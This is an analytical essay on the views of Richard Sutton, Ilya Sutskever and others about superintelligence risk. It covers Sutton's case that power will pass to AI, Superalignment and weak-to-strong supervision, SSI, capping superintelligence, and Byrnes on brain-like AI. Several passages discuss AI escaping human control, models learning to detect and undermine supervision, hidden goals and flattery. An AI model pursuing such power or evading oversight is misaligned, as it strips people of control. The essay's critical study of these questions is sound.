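In the 2015 slides, Sutton also predicted that some AIs will be outside human control and will compete and cooperate with people much as other people do. He said societies will therefore need social, legal, political and cultural mechanisms to make this work out well. He argued that forcing superintelligent systems to serve would turn them into adversaries. In a 2015 talk quoted in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he supposed that everything fails and AI kills everyone, and asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form" of intelligent life.

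He returned to the subject in several talks over about six weeks in 2023. In May, in Edmonton, he traced the fear of AI to human history, in which strong tribes enslaved or slaughtered weak ones, according to fishpoint's review. In June, in Toronto, he suggested that some AI systems, though not things like self-driving cars, might be more like citizens than tools. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that he also cautioned against keeping AI agents in an inferior status, since they might eventually assert themselves as humanity's "successors". On July 7 he gave a keynote called "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to Jacobin, he said that month that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". When the magazine asked him about this, he said biological extinction was not the point, because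 human understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans".

He sounded more optimistic in 2025. In Singapore that June, he said the outcome of AI development would be an "unalloyed good" and called AI the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, according to NUS News. In September he told another Shanghai audience that organizations and people who benefit from fear of AI were stoking it, as Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports. Two weeks later, in the interview with Patel, he granted that there could be bad outcomes.

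An unalloyed good has nothing bad in it, so the Singapore phrase conflicts with the September concession. The rest of the Singapore lecture supports the concession. Sutton said there that AI systems raised in a world where cooperation isn't rational will not cooperate, and that people ought to change that world instead of the AI. If he is right, a good outcome depends on conditions that people have yet to create, and he thinks people are often bad at cooperating. But his language is still hopeful. The abstract of *The future of AI* (2026), a talk he gave in Los Angeles in February, invites people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

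### Whether anyone could stop it

Sutton is right that there is no world authority, but states can forbid one thing without agreeing about how to run the world. Although the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on very little in 1963, that year they and Britain signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. No country has carried out such a test since 1980. Also in 1963, President Kennedy worried about a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s; there are nine today. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 ended almost all production of the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Dozens of countries prohibit human reproductive cloning, and nobody has produced a verified human clone, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about twenty years later.

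Other cases support him. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret program to make them. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, which broke the rules and dismayed most of his colleagues.

Sutton said in 2015 that AI would escape restraint because it has "too much value, too many independent actors". Past restraint of other technologies partly supports him. Ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning were restrained, but industry had substitutes for the chemicals, and hardly anyone needs a cloned human. Nuclear weapons are a harder case for him because many governments wanted them badly. Restraint worked there partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are difficult to make in secret.

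The leading AI models have the same kind of bottleneck, because training them takes huge data centers and chips that very few companies can make. But Sutton's company is trying to build an agent that learns on about 20 watts, and inspectors would have a hard time finding a machine like that. The claim that nobody can stop AI is therefore stronger if Sutton's approach succeeds than if superintelligence needs the enormous scale he considers the wrong path.

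None of these precedents shows that states could hold back a valuable technology forever. States have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but haven't eliminated them. Sutton speaks only of what will happen "over time", so a delay wouldn't refute him. It would still matter, because it would give people time to build the mechanisms he asked for in 2015.

The steps about research are less controversial, and LeCun and Sutskever both accept them. In 2015 Sutton argued that if people are biological machines, researchers will eventually work out how they function and then improve on them with materials that evolution never had. He told Patel that digital minds also have an advantage in learning, because every human child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas an AI system could copy what it has learned to the next one. These are good reasons to doubt that progress would stop at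 the human level. "Sure to happen" is still too strong, since Sutton himself had earlier estimated a one-in-ten chance that human-level AI would never arrive.

### Whether intelligence brings power

Intelligence helps people gain power, but it doesn't determine who is in charge. People who score well on intelligence tests earn somewhat more on average, but inheritance, elections, armies and luck matter too. Physicists designed the atomic bomb, and politicians and generals decided where to drop it. Landymore points out that Sutton, though revered, doesn't make the decisions at the big technology companies.

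The gap in intelligence between people is small, though, compared with the gap between people and other animals. Campanella (2024) describes the "gorilla problem". Gorillas share almost 98% of their genes with humans, but our ancestors developed much bigger brains, and humans came to dominate the world while gorillas stayed as they were. This is probably the best evidence for Sutton's claim that the most intelligent things end up with the power.

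Human history isn't clear evidence that greater intelligence brings power. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and died out. Our own species had roughly its present brain for most of its existence, during which it lived in small bands and controlled very little. Sutton's timeline puts language at 100,000 years ago, agriculture at 10,000, writing at 5,000 and the industrial revolution at 200. Human brains didn't grow in the last 10,000 years, but human power grew enormously because people accumulated knowledge and cooperated in large numbers.

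Patel had brought up something similar, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted this account but called it "a small thing" on top of basic trial-and-error learning. If Henrich is right about where human power comes from, imitation matters a lot for succession, and a very intelligent machine working alone might not get far. But copying would let machines share knowledge more completely than any human culture can, so Sutton may be right that power will pass to AI, though because of shared knowledge, which he plays down.

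He also leaves out how the power would change hands. Greater ability does not by itself bring power, since chess programs have been better than every human player for about two decades without gaining any. AI systems might seek power for themselves, a possibility debated in a separate literature. People could also hand it over without the systems seeking it. If a company let an AI system set its prices and choose its suppliers, and did better than its competitors, they could copy it, and governments could do the same with budgets and defense. After enough of these decisions, people may hold only formal power, because nobody remaining understands the work well enough to take back control. Employees' memory of how to do the work would slow this down, and laws about what AI may own or decide could slow it further.

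At the Toronto session in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said there were "virtually zero instances" in the historical record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. According to Rifat, Sutton agreed. This is hard to accept, because hunters wiped out the moa, a giant flightless bird of New Zealand, and Steller's sea cow soon after finding them, and farming and logging have destroyed many other species. If Agüera y Arcas meant that people rarely set out to eliminate a species because it is less intelligent, he has a point, but it offers little comfort, since people wiped out the moa by hunting it for food.

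### Minds that absorb their copies

Sutton has an unusual worry about powerful AI. An AI system that gets more computing power could use it to make itself more capable, or to create a copy that learns something on the other side of the planet and reports back. Patel had described a future in which a central mind sends out many copies and takes in everything they learn, and Sutton agreed that this would be very powerful.

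Sutton thinks it would be dangerous for an AI to absorb what its copies have learned. If one copy has studied Indonesia, the original might try to read everything the copy knows straight into its own mind. But the copy may have changed too much to fit back in, and its knowledge may contain viruses or hidden goals that could take over the original. "You can lose your mind this way", he told Patel. He expects this kind of corruption to become a major concern and asked, without offering an answer, what cybersecurity would look like when digital minds can split apart and recombine.

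A mind that can't trust its own copies has a reason to treat them as separate agents. This may limit how far one AI system could concentrate power, and it would suit Sutton's preference for many actors who cooperate. But the same distrust makes his optimism harder to understand. If an advanced AI system couldn't reliably find a hidden goal in a copy of itself, people would have even less chance of finding one in a system they had built. And if designed minds were as well understood as he says they will be, somebody could check the incoming knowledge before using it.

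### What follows if it is inevitable

Sutton has given dates for human-level AI but none for the transfer of power. Without a date, the claim that something is inevitable over time commits him to very little. If the chance of succession in any year is a constant $p$, the chance that it has happened after $T$ years is

$$P(T) = 1 - (1-p)^T$$

and this approaches certainty for any $p$ above zero. At 5% a year, succession has a 64% chance of happening within 20 years. At 0.1% a year, the chance over 20 years is 2%, and it takes a thousand years to reach 63%. Both cases are inevitable in Sutton's sense. Anyone alive today would have good reason to prefer the lower rate, and laws, treaties and research choices could all affect which one people get.

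Even if the transfer of power to AI were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good. Everyone dies, and people still put great effort into dying later and with less pain. Sutton's stages of the universe don't show that the transfer would be good either, because they put events in order without ranking them by value. Stars burning out is as much a part of the universe's development as stars forming.

Sutton's fullest answer on value is that humans are not sacred. He told the Wall Street Journal that people are the most interesting part of the universe now but might not always be. If they were keeping the universe from being the best it could be, he thought "it would be OK" for them to go. Someone could share this judgment about what should exist in the long run and still dread how the change comes about.

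Torres (2025), a philosopher who doubts that AI will kill everyone, separates these questions in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* by distinguishing the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad at least insofar as it brings suffering or cuts lives short against people's will, including most of those who think the world would be better without humans. Philosophers disagree about the state. Some see nothing bad in it, so they think the end of the species would be no loss if everybody freely chose not to have children. Others count everything that humanity would have gone on to do as a loss.

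Sutton mostly talks about the world after power passes to AI. If AI systems count as humanity's descendants, as he suggests, humanity may survive in that world even without biological humans. But calling them offspring changes nothing for people who lose their livelihoods or lives during the transition.

Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, and called this very important. That is hard to reconcile with his view that power will inevitably pass to AI. People might each freely choose to augment themselves or hand decisions to AI systems, but those who refused would still have to live in a world run by the others or their machines.

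## Ilya Sutskever: the danger is the power of the system

Sutskever and Sutton expect AI to become equally powerful, but Sutskever sees that power as the danger. In May 2023, while he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio also signed, as did Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award with Sutton. LeCun did not sign, as The Decoder noted at the time.

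### Superalignment

In July 2023 Sutskever and Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, announced a new OpenAI team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years.

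Sutskever and Leike worried mainly about supervision. OpenAI relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback to align its models. People compare a model's answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions become the reward in further training. The method works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Nobody can reliably judge a million lines of complicated code, so the two expected the method to fail for systems much smarter than their supervisors.

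The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align more capable systems. To check the automated researcher, the team would have AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. It would also search automatically for bad behavior and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. These tests were important because an automated researcher that hid its mistakes could pass them on to every system it helped align. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, less than a year into its four-year plan.

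### The weak-to-strong experiment

Superhuman models didn't exist in 2023, so researchers couldn't test how well people would supervise them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which Sutskever and Leike co-authored, used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

They began by fine-tuning the small model on correct answers and recording its accuracy. The small model then labeled new examples, with some mistakes, and the researchers fine-tuned the large model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for how well it could do. The result is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

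$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If a supervisor scored 60%, the student scored 75% and the ceiling were 90%, the student would have recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

Burns and colleagues hoped the student would do more than copy the labels, even though the training rewards it for matching them, because a large pretrained model already knows a great deal. If it can write complicated code, it probably has some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only need to indicate which question it should answer.

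They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | With simple improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | About half, when a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4 | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models are close in size | Higher, especially for large students |
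| Predicting which answers ChatGPT's raters prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Roughly 10 to 20 points more |

The improvement on the language benchmarks came from an extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. For chess, the researchers put models of intermediate size between supervisor and student, so that each model taught one only somewhat larger than itself. No method worked well in every setting.

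The student almost always beat its supervisor. Larger students copied its mistakes less than smaller ones did. But the method did worst at predicting the preferences of ChatGPT's raters. That task is the closest to real alignment work, because companies use such predictions to train their assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

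They also explained why their results might be better than people would get when supervising a more capable model. A model trained on human writing is good at predicting what people would say, including their errors, so it may imitate a human supervisor more easily than the students imitated a small model. Much of what the students knew was also probably in their pretraining data, because people had written about it. Knowledge that no person has can't be in that data, and may be harder to draw out.

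The confidence term is also risky. It helps when a student overrules a bad teacher on a quiz with known answers, but a system that confidently overrules a person explaining what he values is one of the things people fear. The experiment also measured accuracy, which doesn't show whether a system with its own goals would cooperate. Sutskever and Leike had written in a footnote to their announcement that models might learn to detect and undermine supervision.

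Later theoretical work supports the idea, but the result depends on the supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its weak teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. It attributes the limits mainly to the training objective and to the teacher, which has to generalize well and be well calibrated (for example, right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure). People who judge work they can't follow are unlikely to meet that condition.

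### Founding Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he took part in a failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. In June he founded SSI with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. The three announced the company on a "bare-bones website" (Fortune, 2024).

In that announcement, Safe Superintelligence called itself the first "straight-shot" lab, meaning it would build superintelligence without releasing products on the way. It promised to make its systems more capable as quickly as it could while always keeping safety ahead. The founders wrote that their business model would insulate the work from short-term commercial pressure, so they could "scale in peace".

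SSI didn't explain how anyone would know whether safety was ahead of capabilities. A company could, for instance, compare its model's abilities with its own ability to detect deception in the model, and stop when detection fell behind, but SSI described no test of that kind. Eight months later, Fortune (2025) reported that little was known about the company beyond its stated aim. Sutskever had said only that he had identified "a mountain that's a bit different from what I was working on".

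### Why power is the problem

Sutskever gave his fullest account of the danger in his November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. "The whole problem is the power", he said. Future AI will be able to do far more than today's, and he thinks hardly anyone can imagine this, including most people who work on AI. He compared it to young people talking about being old and frail. They can try to picture old age, but then they go back to a life in which none of it is real. Today's models make so many mistakes that they don't feel powerful.

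A sensible goal can become dangerous when the system pursuing it is powerful enough. Suppose an AI system has the goal of reducing the suffering of farm animals, which many people would approve of. If it had about as much influence as a charity, it might persuade some farmers to build better barns. If it were more capable than all governments combined, it might pursue the same goal by ending livestock farming within a year, whatever people thought.

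Sutskever thinks part of the answer may be to avoid building "an RL agent in the usual sense", a system trained to get as much reward as it can. He calls people "semi-RL agents" because they pursue a reward, get tired of it and turn to another. He also mentioned the American government, whose three branches constantly fight each other. He didn't explain how to build an AI system that is similarly not single-minded. Sutton is unlikely to accept the suggestion, since his design is based on maximizing reward.

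Sutskever expected fierce competitors to start working together on safety, and said OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken a small first step. He also predicted that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" once AI began to feel powerful to them, and that governments and the public would want to act.

His prediction about the companies looks right so far. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, an undated statement from late 2026, that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. It called for developers to agree on common safety standards because it was making such decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.

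### Alignment as a problem of generalization

When asked how to make powerful AI go well, Sutskever said that a system's ability to learn human values is fragile, and so is its ability to optimize them once learned. He then asked whether both were "instances of unreliable generalization", the weakness he sees in language models.

For example, a company might train an assistant to be honest by rewarding honest answers to thousands of customers. The assistant could learn not to deceive anyone, or it could learn only not to deceive the customer it is serving. Both rules fit every conversation in the training data, and the difference appears only when the assistant starts negotiating with a supplier on a customer's behalf. If it learned the narrower rule, it learned the value badly. Even if it learned the right rule, it might pursue the value badly by failing to notice, forty messages into a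 difficult negotiation, that a technically true sentence was misleading. An honest person would usually handle both situations without further training.

If Sutskever is right, one discovery could make AI both more useful and safer. A method that lets a system learn the intended skill from a few examples might also let it learn the intended value that way. His doubt about scaling connects with his concern about risk because the unreliability that makes today's models less useful than their test scores suggest would be dangerous in a much more powerful system. This connection may also be why SSI describes safety and capabilities as technical problems to solve "in tandem". Sutskever wants learning that isn't fragile, whereas LeCun would work around the fragility by writing guardrails by hand and freezing them.

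Better generalization may not be enough. A system that generalizes well will be good at working out what people want, but it could use that understanding to exploit them, as a con artist does. Sutskever's point about optimizing values addresses this in principle, but he gave no reason to expect that a system that understands values better will also hold them more firmly. Good generalization can also spread a bad lesson. If human raters tend to prefer flattering answers, a system that learns quickly and applies its lessons everywhere could become very good at flattery.

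Sutskever's evidence that reliable generalization is possible is that people learn to drive in about ten hours, which he attributes to a robust inner sense of how well they are doing. But he allowed for exceptions such as addiction, and noted that hunger, once a good guide to what the body needed, misleads people now that food is abundant. He worries that AI could fail in the same way when its surroundings change. Many people who learned human values well have also done terrible things once they had power.

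The weak-to-strong results give some evidence on whether capability and alignment improve together. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language benchmarks, but they didn't improve much with size at predicting raters' preferences. The students were pretrained language models, which Sutskever thinks generalize badly, so he could say that a better learner would do better. But he hasn't published his ideas for one, and he told Patel that questions about what much better generalization would bring are "still unanswerable".

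### An AI that cares for sentient life

Sutskever thinks AI companies have all settled on the idea of an AI that improves itself because there are fewer ideas than companies. He suggested it would be better to build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically", meaning every being that can feel.

Sutskever thinks it may be easier to make an AI care about all sentient life than about humans alone, because the AI will itself be sentient. He argued that human empathy arises because people understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, which is the most efficient way. This would explain why people feel for animals, even though nobody trained them to. An AI that understood other minds through its model of its own mind might come to care about them in the same way.

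The argument relies on AI being sentient, which nobody has shown and which Sutskever stated without defending. An AI that felt nothing could still use its model of itself to predict what people do without caring about them, as a chess player predicts an opponent's moves by asking what she would do in his place. Human empathy for animals is also a discouraging precedent, because people love their dogs but slaughter tens of billions of land animals a year for food. Sutskever acknowledged that this empathy might not be big enough.

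Empathy is usually strongest toward those who are most alike, and other AI systems would be more like the AI than people are. Patel raised a related objection. He said that if people solved alignment, it wasn't clear they should use it to make AI care about all sentient life. He expected there to be trillions and eventually quadrillions of sentient AIs, with humans a tiny fraction of all sentient beings. If the aim was for humans to keep some control of the future, caring about all sentient life seemed the wrong criterion.

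An AI that gave every sentient being equal weight and added up their welfare could do people great harm. There are about eight billion people, so in a world with a trillion sentient AIs, people would be less than 1% of the total. The AI would favor a policy that took 100 units of welfare from each person and gave each AI one unit, because the gain of 1,000 billion is larger than the loss of 800 billion. An AI could care about sentient beings in some other way, for instance by refusing to harm anyone for the benefit of others, but Sutskever didn't describe what caring would involve.

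He accepted that his criterion might not be the best but thought it had merit, and said companies would benefit from a short list of ideas to draw on when the time came. He seems fairly flexible about which idea they choose. Later in the interview, he said the first real superintelligence should care for sentient life, care for people, be democratic, or combine some of these. If the first several very powerful systems cared about humanity, he thought things could go well "for quite some time". For the longer run, he reluctantly suggested that people might merge with AI.

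### Capping the strongest systems

Sutskever also told Patel that it would be "materially helpful" if someone capped the power of the most powerful superintelligence, though he wasn't sure how. He imagined computing clusters the size of a continent, and said it would be good to have "some kind of agreement" to restrain truly powerful systems.

OpenAI has since made a similar proposal, calling in a late-2026 statement for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Much like Sutskever, OpenAI reasons that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

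A limit needs a measurement, and OpenAI thinks the most promising is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the actual $i$-th token, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and lower is better.

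Perplexity would be a poor measure of the power of the system Sutskever wants to build. The system would start out like a brilliant 15-year-old who still has nearly everything to learn. When released, it might predict text worse than current language models, yet surpass every human expert within a few years. A cap on computing power would be easier to check, but a better learning method, which SSI is looking for, would get more out of the same machines.

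Sutskever expects some natural limits on any one system's power. He thinks several superintelligent AIs will appear at roughly the same time, and that competing companies will specialize, with one AI excellent at litigation, for example, and others at other work. Patel objected that a single company might get the fast learner first, set copies of it to learn every job in the economy, and combine what they learned. Sutskever, who worries about such a concentration of power, called this a valid argument but said his "strong intuition" was that it wouldn't happen.

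### The straight shot and his change of mind

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever said "maybe". In favor of the plan, he said that companies selling products have to join a "rat race" and make difficult trade-offs, while a company without products can focus on research and come out when it is ready.

Sutskever gave two reasons why SSI might change course. Building superintelligence might take too long, and he sees great value in people being able to see powerful AI out in the world. He said the point was to "communicate the AI, not the idea", because an essay about what AI will do has far less effect than seeing an AI do it.

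Patel added an engineering argument similar to LeCun's comparison with jetliners. He couldn't think of another field where people had made something safe mainly by thinking about it in advance. Bugs in the Linux operating system, for example, are harder to find than they were decades ago because people used it, noticed the failures and fixed them. Sutskever replied that he would release a superintelligence gradually even under the straight-shot plan, and that the only question was what to release first.

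A company can release AI gradually in two ways. It can release weak systems first and stronger ones later, so that people meet each new danger while it is still small, or it can build one very strong learner in private and then give it more users and responsibilities over time. Sutskever's reply describes the second, which gives people less warning. Later in the interview he moved toward the first. He said he had changed his mind over the past year and now put more weight on "AI being deployed incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect SSI's plans.

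The AI Sutskever has in mind would learn on the job, which makes gradual release both more necessary and harder to check. Such a system can't be fully tested beforehand because it will learn most of what it needs after release. A company could verify that its new superintelligence was honest and careful on the first day, but the system could then spend a year learning from a business that rewards neither honesty nor care. Whether its values would survive depends on how well they generalize, so Sutskever's release plan depends on the same unsolved problem as the rest of his approach.

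### What the company has done

SSI has shown few results in public, but it raised $1 billion within four months of its launch and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported in April 2025 that Alphabet and Nvidia had invested, days after Alphabet announced that it would sell SSI access to its AI chips. Sutskever refused Meta's offer to buy the company. Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta, and Sutskever says nobody else from SSI went with him.

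On July 27, 2026, SSI and NVIDIA (2026) announced a long-term partnership that will give SSI access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems and increase its computing power about tenfold. Nvidia also made what it called a substantial investment but did not announce the amount. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (October 2026) cites The Economist's figures of $5 billion from Nvidia and $8 billion in total. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total at $7 billion in late August.

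Eight months before the Nvidia deal, Sutskever told Patel that SSI already had enough computing power to prove its ideas, because its competitors spend so much on serving customers. He pointed out that the original transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took no more than 64 of the chips available in 2017. He also said that building the very best system takes much more computing power than testing an idea, so the deal doesn't contradict his earlier claim. The tenfold increase could mean that SSI has an idea worth testing at scale, but outsiders can't tell.

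Rumors of a product began in August 2026. According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast early that month that SSI planned to release its first model before September. On August 25 Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm a16z, said he had access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year. He didn't name it, but a16z is an investor in SSI, so he had a way to see its model early and a reason to praise it. Another commentator repeated an unverified rumor that a smaller lab had made a breakthrough in continual learning. No release seems to have followed by December, and nobody has confirmed that Casado's model was SSI's.

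机器之心 reported in August that SSI had published no research, on safety or anything else, in its two years, and that for much of that time its website had carried little more than a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. SSI may be doing excellent safety work in private, but its public case consists of its name, a promise that safety will stay ahead of capabilities, and Sutskever's interviews.

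Other new labs are also slow to sell products. Singh cited The Economist's finding that fewer than 35% of 29 such labs had one, though slightly more than half had published code. SSI's secrecy probably helps it protect its ideas from competitors. It also prevents other researchers from finding mistakes in its safety methods. Such scrutiny was one of the aims of the Superalignment team. Sutskever and Leike wrote in 2023 that solving the alignment problem would include convincing the machine-learning and safety communities that the team had solved it.

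## Whether doubt about language models should lower concern about AI risk

Sutskever sees doubt about language models as a reason to worry, because the unreliability he sees in them would be dangerous in a stronger system. Others are less worried, reasoning that if the leading method can't produce superhuman machines, those machines must be a long way off. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks they are wrong to be reassured, because he expects whatever replaces language models to be more dangerous. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that a machine doesn't have to be superhuman to do serious damage.

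### The argument that there is time

In a blog post called "Why I am not an AI doomer", the writer Sarah Constantin concludes that doubt about language models is a reason for less concern. According to the summary in Byrnes (2023), *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, she agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do the whole range of human intellectual work, is possible. She also agrees that it would kill everyone by default, and that making it value human life would be difficult and perhaps impossible. But she doesn't expect it soon, or from scaling language models. She therefore disagrees with people who fear extinction only about when and how it would happen, and Byrnes thinks she should have picked a different title.

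Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One replied, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another said the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models.

A long delay in finding a replacement for language models would help by giving researchers more years to work on safety and governments more years to write laws. But doubt about language models justifies calm only if the delay will be long and people will use the time.

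Scott Alexander disputes the first of these conditions in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new method and asks how big a breakthrough it would take. To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. If the last breakthrough of a given size came $t$ years ago, the chance of waiting more than another $y$ years for the next one is

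$$P(\text{wait} > y) = \frac{t}{t+y}$$

There is an even chance of another breakthrough within $t$ years, and a one-in-four chance within a third of that time.

| Last breakthrough of this size | Years ago | Even chance of another within | One-in-four chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 9 years | 3 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16 years | about 5 years |
| Multi-layer neural network (1967) | 59 | 59 years | about 20 years |

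Alexander works out only the cases of the transformer and deep learning, because he thinks AGI will almost certainly use neural networks and probably deep learning. He estimates that even someone who thinks AGI needs an advance as big as deep learning should give that advance a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. The last row applies the same formula to an older breakthrough, and its result would justify much less concern. How much doubt about language models should lower concern depends mostly on how much of today's technology a skeptic would discard. LeCun and Sutskever would both keep deep learning, while Sutton wants to rework it thoroughly.

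The formula is crude because it uses only the time since the last breakthrough. It estimates when another big advance will come without showing that this advance would supply what AGI still needs. If AGI needs two such advances, the wait is longer. Alexander argues that other factors point to a shorter wait. AI has far more researchers than it used to, and most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went to scaling up. The data centers now exist, so a company could give a new method enormous computing power almost at once.

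He also argues that companies have no reason to risk trying a new method while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he thinks they would try existing proposals until one succeeded, and progress would resume after a few months of confusion. This assumes that one of the proposals would work. Continual learning is an obvious reason to doubt that, since Sutton says the field has needed a solution to it for forty years.

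Byrnes writes that even if AGI were 25 years away, it would call for urgent work now, since people plan that far ahead for retirement, infrastructure and climate change. He expects superhuman AI in "probably 5–25 years", which overlaps heavily with the dates Sutskever and LeCun have given. Thane Ruthenis is just as pessimistic about language models in *A bear case* (2025), yet he thinks that by default everyone will die within a year of the arrival of the approach that does work. A commenter on the post called that extremely overconfident, which seems right, but his doubt about language models doesn't rule that outcome out.

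Doubt about language models is a good reason to expect no catastrophe from superhuman AI in the next two or three years. It affects the longer-term risk only through what people do in the meantime, and people who stop worrying because they have time are unlikely to use that time to reduce the risk.

### The argument that the successor will be worse

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that doubt about language models should not lower concern about AI risk. He thinks language models will never be able to do things like founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. But he expects that a different kind of AI, built on the learning methods of the human brain, will. His evidence that such methods exist is the brain, whose design must be simple enough to fit in the genome and which has produced farming, science and rockets without modification.

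In 2023 Byrnes called himself a "plateau-ist" about language models. In June 2026 he added a note regretting the word, because he never meant that the models would stop improving. Each version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the last, he wrote, but chess engines aren't going to take over the world. In the same way, language models could keep getting better at some things and stay bad at others that matter more. Most benchmark results of the past two years therefore don't count against his view, but this also makes it harder to test. A test would require someone to name beforehand a task that language models will not master, as he did with the billion-dollar company.

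He has two main reasons for thinking that the successor will be more dangerous. One is that it will arrive abruptly and need little computing power. He guesses that training a human-level system from scratch will take about a thousandth of the computing power that companies were using to train language models in 2022, an amount that one gaming graphics card could supply. He thinks getting from a system that looks irrelevant to a superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of work, over two years at most. The AI 2027 scenario, in which language models get there, puts the same work at millions of person-years.

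If Byrnes is right, today's plans for supervising AI would mostly fail. Governments could watch every large data center and still miss the tens of thousands of people able to train a superintelligence. Developers would have no weak versions in wide use to learn from. He also thinks that campaigns against giant language models could backfire, because researchers working on alternatives can present their own work as the safe choice. He believes most of these researchers are sincere but mistaken. LeCun, whose company describes its planned systems as controllable and safe, fits this description closely, though he would say that controllability is the purpose of his design.

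The other reason concerns character. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that a language model gets its abilities almost entirely by imitating human text. He gives a made-up example of a model asked for a difficult proof, whose chance of a correct answer is $10^{-50}$ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, and 30% after later reinforcement learning. Pretraining multiplies the chance by $10^{47}$, and the later training multiplies it by 300. The model picks up habits from the text along with abilities. When someone in ordinary text behaves kindly, the kindness is usually genuine, so a model that imitates such text will usually stay kind when circumstances change.

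Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would learn about people without copying them. His example is Ahmed, a man queuing for ice cream. A system that watched him would learn that standing in the queue leads to ice cream, but would join only if it already wanted some. Likewise, it would learn from watching kind people how kindness works and what it achieves, but it wouldn't want to be kind unless its builders had found a way to give it that desire. He argues that people tend to miss this because most of them are born wanting to fit in and find it hard to imagine a mind that doesn't.

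If this is right, anyone whose optimism rests on language models should become less optimistic on learning that something else will replace them. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that its author's estimate of the danger has fallen over the last half-decade, mainly because of properties of language models, which is Byrnes's argument in reverse.

A long comment under the first of Byrnes's 2025 essays disputes that superintelligence would arrive abruptly. The commenter expects weak versions of any new method to come first, running inefficiently on huge clusters and probably combined with language models. On this view, somebody would use a far bigger machine to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter also argues that a simple idea can take years to exploit. Language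 models took many years to build, even though the commenter thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern ones work.

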